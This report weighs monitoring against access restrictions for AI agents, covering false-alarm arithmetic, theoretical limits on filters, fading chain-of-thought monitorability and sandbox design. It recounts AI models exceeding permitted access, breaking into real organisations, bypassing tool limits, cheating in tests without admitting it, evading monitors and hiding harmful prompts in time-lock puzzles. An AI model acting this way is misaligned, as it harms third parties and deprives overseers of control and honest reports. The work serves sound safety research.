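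A cascade cannot detect more than its first stage does, because later stages receive only the cases it flags. The first-stage classifier should therefore be set to flag borderline cases, and someone needs to check samples of what it lets through.

### What developers do now

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system for monitoring the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief, a technology news site, a GPT-5.4 Thinking model read the agents' tool use and internal reasoning within 30 minutes of an interaction ending. It assigned each case a category and a severity level, and people reviewed the suspicious ones. A system like this can uncover a pattern of misbehaviour, but it would have flagged the password theft only after the data had been taken. OpenAI hoped that faster reviews might eventually allow checks before an action runs.

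Anthropic already uses a classifier to check its coding agent's actions before they run, which can prevent harm. But the classifier has to assess an action before its result is available, and every check adds a delay.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more stages. Layer 0 is activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. People then respond to what the layers find. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has testers try to get past it, and audits current internal traffic. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

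The Hugging Face break-in shows why coverage matters, because it happened where OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany said the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry argues that nobody had actually tried monitoring. Henry is right that an incident where the monitor was off is little evidence of how well monitors work. But OpenAI was assessing its own product against an incident it had already studied, and a day's warning would have helped only if the security team had acted on it.

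OpenAI's listed safeguards against cyberattacks for outside users of GPT-5.4 Thinking include a conversation monitor, enforcement against the actors behind misuse, and trust-based access, which is closer to restriction. The company doesn't present monitoring as sufficient on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines it with alignment training, sealed environments and safeguards that block harmful requests.

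### The argument for relying on monitoring

Supporters of monitoring can make their case with four premises:

1. The same action can be harmful or useful, depending on who asked for it and why.
2. A restriction stops the action in both cases, while a monitor can stop the harmful use and allow the useful one.
3. Agents will cause harms that nobody anticipated, and monitoring can reveal them and adapt to them.
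4. Monitoring produces evidence that helps engineers repair a system and helps courts and regulators establish what happened.

If these conditions hold, monitoring preserves more of an agent's usefulness than restriction does, as long as it catches enough harm in time.

The premise that harm depends on context is easy to support. Companies send their own staff fake password-stealing emails as a training exercise, so an agent that drafts one may be doing legitimate work, which a ban on writing such emails would also prevent. But this dependence on context makes monitoring harder. The text of the email is the same in both cases, so a monitor needs the context to tell them apart, and a criminal can falsely claim to work for the security department. The case for monitoring is strongest where the monitor can check the claim, for example against a list of the company's own addresses.

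A monitor preserves more of an agent's useful uses when it raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic's classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so it leaves nearly all ordinary coding work undisturbed. A monitor that flags over a quarter of the conversations in which an agent has properly refused a request disrupts much more, especially if every flag ends the session.

The adaptation premise rests on the fact that designers can't list every failure in advance. OpenAI makes this point on its alignment blog, where it describes using reasoning models to study how users react to a model's replies. Users' reactions can show that a reply failed them even when they don't realise anything went wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring during training and deployment with fixed tests for known risks.

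Restrictions can change quickly too, since removing a tool from an agent may take minutes. Monitoring is useful mainly because it can reveal that a change is needed. Not every monitor has this advantage. The ready-made safety classifiers in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark had no category for prompt injection, so they would have needed new instructions or training to detect it. By the time a monitor has been adapted to catch a harm it first missed, somebody may already have suffered that harm. This may be acceptable when the harm is a clumsy sales pitch, but it is much less acceptable when medical records are stolen.

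In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could reconstruct much of what happened because the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, including their chains of thought. Such records can also show whether a user asked for an attack, which helps determine who is responsible. Laws that require companies to report incidents, covered later, depend on someone having these records.

However, using the evidence can be expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read the material, and still doubted whether the models' reports were accurate. A small company or a court would struggle to do the same.

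### Reading users' conversations

The privacy objection is that watching an agent usually means reading what people tell it. Someone might ask an assistant about a medical condition or a plan to leave a job, and few would expect a stranger at the company to read that conversation. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They add that false alarms can send harmless conversations to human reviewers.

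One reply is that software does most of the reading and people see only what it flags. The strength of this reply depends on the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 10%, reviewers would see 100,000 out of a million harmless conversations, compared with 4,000 at a rate of 0.4%. Some users will also object to automated reading, particularly if the company stores the results.

Companies can also remove identifying details from conversations before analysing them. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI removed such details from conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the new replies for safety-relevant behaviour. This lets a company estimate how often a model misbehaves without knowing who the users are. It is less useful for stopping an attack in progress, when the company needs to know which account to suspend. The content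 of a conversation can also reveal who someone is, even without a name attached.

A third possibility is to show the monitor less. In the benchmark, the monitor that saw only the latest message detected 78% of decomposition attacks, while the one that judged the same actions but saw the whole conversation detected 94%. The more private design therefore missed almost four times as many. Monitoring intrudes less on privacy where an agent handles no personal conversations, as when a developer monitors its own test runs. A restriction such as a spending cap doesn't require anyone to read the conversation, which is an advantage wherever it would prevent the same harm.

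## The limits of detection

Relying on monitoring makes sense only if monitors catch enough harm in time. Harm may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones, or so quick that the alarm comes too late. Computer scientists have also proved that certain monitors cannot detect some kinds of harm, and today's monitors have less evidence to work with as models improve.

### Rare harm and false alarms

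In the earlier example, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate overwhelmed its reviewers, and a much better monitor can do the same. Suppose again that 100 of a company's million agent sessions are harmful, but the monitor now has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,098 flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 840 hours to find 99 harmful sessions.

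Those rates are close to what a good monitor achieves. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) improved a monitor over three rounds of simulated attacks until it missed 6% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

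share of flags that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Half the flags are real when true flags and false alarms are equal in number. If p, the share of cases that are harmful, is 1 in 10,000, this requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, since even perfect detection would add only one true flag.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
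|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The 0.4% false-alarm rate of the classifier for Anthropic's coding agent applies to single actions. If the classifier's errors were independent, about 18% of sessions of 50 harmless actions would contain at least one false alarm.

It is also hard to confirm that a monitor is good enough. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs to run the monitor on about 30,000 sessions known to be harmless and get no false alarms. For manipulation, trained raters often disagree about the same conversation, so mistakes in the labels would be too common for a tester to measure a rate that low.

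The usual reply is that flags only need to narrow down what reviewers check. In the example, harm is about a hundred times more common among flagged sessions than among all sessions, so a second check is much easier. A second stage that performed as well as the one in Anthropic's classifier would leave 88 real flags and 500 false ones, so 15% would be real. A third would raise the share to about 76%, but the three stages together would miss 22 of the original 100 harmful sessions. These figures are probably optimistic, because models that review the same record tend to make the same mistakes.

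Some harm isn't rare. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests sometimes attempted it. If 5% of sessions were harmful, 84% of the flags from the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. False alarms are therefore a much smaller problem for a developer watching its own models in difficult tests than for a company looking for a few criminals among millions of customers.

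### Harm that comes before the response

One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. A security alert told staff about the attack, but the systems' secure design stopped it. AISI says the attack did no damage, but could have succeeded if the systems had not been built securely.

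Detection prevents harm only when:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is done

The system that OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed its coding agents' work within 30 minutes of a session ending. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour. An edit to a file with a saved earlier version is easy to reverse, but if an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it but can't make the old one secret again.

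Influence on people is often quick too. The bookshop's assistant affects a customer as soon as the customer reads its reply, and a refund reverses the purchase but not a changed opinion. Other influence is gradual, with no single moment when it occurs. If a companion chatbot makes someone more dependent on it over several months, most of the harm may have happened before the pattern is visible.

One way to fix the timing is to check actions before they run. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review when an agent makes a mistake or attempts something unauthorised. Checking first slows the agent down, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the delay as prohibitive at scale. It also makes false alarms more disruptive, which worsens the rarity problem. A monitor that reports to a reviewer the next day takes up the reviewer's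 time, while one that blocks actions automatically interrupts 9,999 innocent sessions in the example above.

A company can limit blocking to actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, deleting, paying or publishing, and review the rest afterwards. It can also hold every large payment overnight, a restriction that gives a slow monitor time to work.

Some harm develops slowly enough to leave time for detection. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, and the simulated password theft described earlier ran for 43 messages after the agent first committed to harm. Late detection can also protect later victims. If a flaw would cause a hundred bad refunds and the company notices it after the third, monitoring has prevented 97. Late detection therefore helps with small, repeated harms, but it is little use when the first case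 is already serious, as when an agent leaks a hospital's patient records.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some critics argue on mathematical grounds that monitoring cannot work. The most useful result for testing this claim is about ordinary software. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before it breaks them. The monitor has access to each step as it happens, but not to what the program would do in other circumstances.

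Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules against a bad event that shows up at a definite point in a single run. An example is "After opening the customer records, the agent sends no email." The monitor tracks whether the agent has opened the records and, if it has, stops the next email.

A rule that requires something to happen eventually, such as "the assistant answers every complaint", is not a safety property. However long the monitor has waited for an answer, one may still come, so the assistant never breaks the rule at any particular moment.

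A monitor also cannot detect violations of rules that compare one run with another, and these rules matter more for the bookshop. Suppose a regulator requires that payments from publishers have no effect on what the assistant recommends. In one conversation, the assistant recommends a sponsored crime novel. It might have recommended the same novel without the payment, so the conversation is compatible with the rule. Whether the payment made a difference depends on what the assistant would have said without it, and the monitor never sees that run.

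Both problems have workarounds. Requiring the assistant to answer every complaint within a day sets a definite moment of failure, so a monitor can detect the breach, although stopping the assistant won't produce the answer. For sponsored books, an auditor can run the same conversation many times with and without the list of sponsors and compare the results. The bookseller can also withhold the list from the assistant, as discussed earlier, so that nobody needs to detect its influence.

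Schneider's proof also assumes that the monitor can only stop the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor able to suppress or insert individual actions can enforce some additional rules. The proof also covers only exact enforcement. A monitor that detects sponsored books turning up suspiciously often across ten thousand conversations may still be right, even though no single conversation proves anything.

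In another respect, the result overstates what monitoring can do, because it doesn't account for how hard the bad event is to recognise. "The assistant never lies to a customer" has the form of a safety property, but a monitor can't detect violations without a way to determine what is true.

### What Rice's theorem implies

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People sometimes conclude from this that nobody can ever tell whether an AI system is safe.

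The proof relies on the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the user's files if P stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker for harm would also determine whether P stops. Since no algorithm can do this for every P, a perfect checker cannot exist.

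This rules out a checker that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes answers "not sure", and a cautious company could refuse to run any program its checker can't clear. It also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, which engineers sometimes produce for software in aircraft and railway signals.

Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. A deployed language model with fixed limits on its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are far too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^5,000 different inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical because of the number of inputs, which is a separate problem from the one Rice's proof addresses.

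Most importantly, the theorem is about everything a program might ever do, while a monitor usually judges what an agent is doing now. A monitor can detect that an agent has just asked to delete a database without predicting the agent's whole future. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to prove before release that an arbitrary agent will never cause harm. Keeping an agent off the internet doesn't require such a proof if the agent runs on a machine without a network connection.

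### Filters that are weaker than the model

More recently, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) examined filters that sit outside a language model and check its prompts or answers. The paper's first theorem concerns prompts and depends on time-lock puzzles.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that takes a long time to open. In the classic version, opening it requires repeatedly squaring a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The sender has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to n. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and adding more computers doesn't help because each squaring needs the previous result.

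Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could lock a harmful request in a puzzle that takes time to solve, then hide the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose would recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the condition more exactly. If the model runs for t steps, the theorem covers filters that run for well under t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a thousand.

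The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Many cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter is much faster than the model and cannot see inside it.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to have room for a hidden puzzle.
- Somebody has built or altered the model so that it looks for puzzles and opens them.

The theorem shows that every honest model has a malicious version that would be open to this attack. It does not show that any given deployed model is already open to it, as Marinov and Fitzgerald point out in their notes on a lecture by Gluch, and this is the most important limit on the result. The realistic danger is that a company installs a model from a source it has no reason to trust and relies on a filter with less computing power than the model to control it. The theorem also leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model could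 work. Such a filter would be expensive to run, and the company would have to trust it too.

The second theorem concerns filters on the model's answers, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies when neither the filter nor the model can judge whether an answer is harmful, because the harm depends on long-term consequences. Ball and colleagues give the example of an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. The theorem does not apply, for example, to a filter that only has to check whether a payment exceeds €500.

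Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot provide safety on their own, and that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. This supports giving monitors more information. The paper's earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), argued more broadly that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. The theorems do not establish this broader claim, because they do not rule out a separate judge that is as capable as the model and has access to its internals.

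### Evidence that fades

A monitor that works well today may work less well on the next model. In May 2026, AISI warned that the evidence that overseers rely on was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on AISI's tests of new models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

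The chain of thought is worth monitoring because models need to write down long reasoning. AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

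*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, reached a similar figure from a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and programming. It estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. That length was probably 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That estimate is shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without this assumption, their main estimate rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the estimate falls to about a minute and a half. Astra's performance was also very uneven. It was nearly perfect at questions about cause and effect but solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles.

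A 40-minute break-in also differs from a 40-minute maths problem, which supplies all its information at the start. An intruder has to try things, read the results and adjust, and these steps leave traces even if the reasoning doesn't. The result is still a problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, because a short plan may no longer appear in the text.

The decline seems to come from ordinary progress. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), found that models become better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text in initial training, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies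 for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

AISI tested how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to leave specified content out of it. 凤凰网 reports that newer models did better but struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use. Researchers also had models try to escape weak simulated sandboxes under a monitor that checked only their actions. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones, but it still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex steps.

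Developers report that some newer models are harder to monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon model is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". But a model that is harder to monitor may still behave better. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. It also says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so.

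Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one AISI test. Testers measure every detection rate in this area on staged cases, so the rates may not carry over to real use if models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Asking a model what it did may not fill the gaps in detection. In AISI's cheating study, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The study counted any action outside the scope of the task or against the rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules.

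The models' written reasoning was not much more useful for detecting cheating, because they often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides how much to write at each step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI detected the cheating because its monitor and staff reviewed the full record of reasoning and actions. The study is good evidence that monitoring can catch what a model doesn't admit. AISI still treats its counts as minimums. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no undetected cheating, but it has no independent way to check.

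Developers can try to get more evidence from a model. Guan and colleagues found that asking follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers, improved monitorability. This is more promising than asking for a confession, since the monitor doesn't have to believe the answer. Simple probes of internal activations already have some commercial uses, but more advanced ways to read a model's internals are still experimental.

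AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A company that relies on a monitor therefore needs to retest it whenever the underlying model changes, and to decide beforehand what to do if the detection rate has dropped.

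## Limits on what an agent can reach

Engineers build limits on access into the software and hardware around an agent. For example, they can run it without a network connection. A model that plans without writing down its reasoning is harder to monitor, but this limit still applies to it.

### Isolation, permissions, caps and approval

Engineers often run risky agents in a sandbox, a computing environment where a program can run code and change files without affecting anything outside it. The strictest sandboxes have no internet access. In August 2026, Anthropic asked outside testers to allow only one connection by default, to the model, which normally runs on the developer's computers. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't take them.

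Under the old security principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), adds that an agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) should expire quickly and be easy to revoke.

Permissions get harder to manage when one agent passes work to another. A person with little authority might get a powerful agent to do something that the person may not do directly. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule to prevent this. If C₁ is the set of permissions held by the person who starts a job, and C₂ to Cₙ are those of the agents that handle it in turn, then:

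authority of the last agent = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set are kept. Suppose a clerk can read orders and issue refunds, a planning agent can do both and also send email, and a helper agent can read orders and send email. On this job, the helper can only read orders, because that is the only permission all three share.

Combining a spending cap with a rate cap sets a ceiling on losses:

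maximum loss = cap per payment × payments per hour × hours until someone steps in

An agent that can issue five refunds an hour of up to €20 each can lose at most €6,000 over a 60-hour weekend. Without the hourly cap, it might lose that much in minutes. Caps do less to limit the harm from a single action, such as publishing a customer list.

A company can require human approval for some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that people approve too readily when they see many requests, so it makes sense to save approval for actions that nobody can undo. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out another weakness. An approver judges the action on the screen, but the agent may have broken a rule several steps earlier, or an attacker may have led it to the request through steps that each looked innocent. The approver therefore also needs a record of the earlier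 steps that is short enough to read.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Ordinary permissions do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent uses permissions it properly holds. For example, an email assistant needs permission to read messages and send replies, and those same permissions let it forward the user's bank statements if a stranger's message contains an instruction to do so.

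Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by limiting combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes text from sources that nobody has vetted.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The email assistant has all three properties. Its designer could remove one by having it save replies as drafts for the user to send, or by restricting it to messages from known colleagues. Meta accepts an agent with all three only if it is supervised, for example through human approval, or subject to some other reliable check. The rule is easy to apply but crude, because an agent without access to private data can still read a planted instruction and then post spam or vandalise a public web page.

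CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, makes finer distinctions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The request passes through the system as follows:

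1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and email it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program step by step.
3. A second model reads the notes. It has no tools, and it can only return the address and the name.
4. The interpreter labels both items as coming from the notes, and records who is allowed to see the document.
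5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a rule written in advance. For example, a document may go only to someone who already has access to it. If the check fails, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's files. The assistant cannot do this, because the program has no deletion step and nothing the second model returns can add one. The attacker might still fool the second model into returning the attacker's address, but then the rule in step 5 would block the email unless the user approved it.

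The attacker could still replace the document's name with that of an outdated contract that Bob is also allowed to see, and the system would send him the wrong file. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, planted text could make the summary false, and the system would have no forbidden action to block. The protection also depends on someone having written the right rules.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, about one-twelfth fewer. Some of the loss is hard to avoid, because a planner that can't read untrusted text can't carry out a request such as "Do whatever my landlord's email asks." Newer models may plan better, so the gap could be different today. A drop of seven percentage points seems acceptable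 for an assistant that handles bank accounts. It would probably be much larger for a company whose agents mostly follow instructions in incoming messages.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

An enforced limit prevents an action even if the agent decides to take it, unlike a limit that is only stated in the text the agent reads.

An agent can exceed a limit that is stated but not enforced, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In six runs, models broke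 into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The prompts in this case contained no prohibitions, including on where the models could look, and they described the environment incorrectly. The false description may have given the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In its first report, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real.

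Better instructions would probably have helped somewhat. When researchers reran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it examined in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated, though the same reasoning could not have opened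 a closed connection.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Besides the blocking classifier described earlier, it moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and asked outside testers to take several precautions:

- They should verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- They should have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
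- They should confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't.
- They should phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid mere descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access."

### Agents that work around restrictions

An enforced limit may block only some of the routes to a harmful action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. In other cases, Claude reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

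Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the summer's break-ins, but they are still useful evidence about restrictions. The limits on the fetching tool blocked certain requests but left the agent on the live web with a task to finish, so it found another way. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* had warned in March that constraints added afterwards can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated.

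Anthropic responded with a broader limit, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This closes every route to live websites, including undiscovered ones, but it also stops tests that have a good reason to use the web.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the agents' internet access unrestricted. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its testers wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The testers also disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and nobody told them not to use it for anything else.

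The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. One of these runs, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, included two of the actions. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

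Several causes combined to take agents outside the intended scope. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving it. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

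The sandbox protected the institute's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it offered much less protection to everyone else. It also didn't fully separate the runs from one another, because one agent left public messages online that later agents found and used.

General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute acknowledged that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

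AISI then paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and changed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of them. Staff must now justify internet access case by case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

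All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so a sealed environment would have prevented every one. It would also have stopped the agents from getting the tools they were supposed to download. Tighter controls can let an agent reach a site that hosts tools while blocking most others. But an agent may misuse a permitted site, so the institute has reason to keep real-time monitoring as well.

### Losing what made the agent useful

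Critics object that limiting what an agent can reach removes the capability that made it useful. This is true of some limits. A travel assistant without access to airlines' websites can't book a flight, and a test without internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model.

Sometimes an agent can be given a substitute that preserves most of the value of unrestricted access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI has replaced live internet access with a stored copy of the web when training its most advanced models. A model can still practise searching and reading, but if it fills in a form on a stored page, the form isn't sent to anyone. The copy gets out of date, which probably matters less in training than when a user asks for current train times.

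Limits on what an agent can reach are weakest when the useful action and the harmful action need the same access. An agent that pays suppliers must be able to move money. Its designer can restrict it to known suppliers and cap the amounts, but the agent can still pay a known supplier for goods that never arrived. Someone has to check the invoices or accept the remaining risk.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

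Permissions normally apply to one action at a time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a company's database and send email. Both are ordinary office tasks, but together they let the agent send confidential data to an outsider. Removing either permission would prevent this but make the agent much less useful.

The same problem can involve two agents. Suppose a bank has one agent that advises on company mergers and another that trades shares, and the law requires the bank to keep information about pending deals away from trading. If the advisory agent reads about a deal and sends the trading agent a request for help, information about the deal may reach the trading agent even though both agents have stayed within their permissions. Reviewing only one agent's permissions will not reveal the problem.

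*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, whose subtitle is *Policies on Paths*, proposes rules that take the agent's earlier steps into account. Each rule is a function:

probability of a violation = P(agent, steps so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

Ordinary access control is a special case in which the function ignores the agent's earlier steps. The previous section's rule that an agent sends no email after opening the customer records depends on those steps. The rule is a restriction if the function returns 1 for a forbidden email and 0 otherwise. It becomes a form of monitoring if a classifier instead estimates the probability that an email is forbidden.

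An agent with ten tools can combine them in a million different ways over six steps, so nobody writing path rules can examine every sequence in advance. A broad rule covers more sequences but blocks more legitimate work. The rule about customer records, for instance, would stop an agent from emailing a customer their own invoice. CaMeL can avoid some of these unnecessary blocks by tracking which data goes into the email, not just what the agent has read. Path rules also still need isolation, because an agent that can write code might build its own way to send email and bypass the tool that the rule controls.

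The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Tallam also argues for basing decisions on a session's history, and built the component that makes those decisions. Each decision took only a few millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Tallam hasn't tested a full system on a live agent, and it is unclear how much useful work history-based rules would block.

### Limits that someone set up wrongly

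When a restriction is missing, the agent keeps working and no alarm goes off. This is partly why Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Finding the damage afterwards took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude run a second check on 9.2 million of them. This search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A separate review of internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

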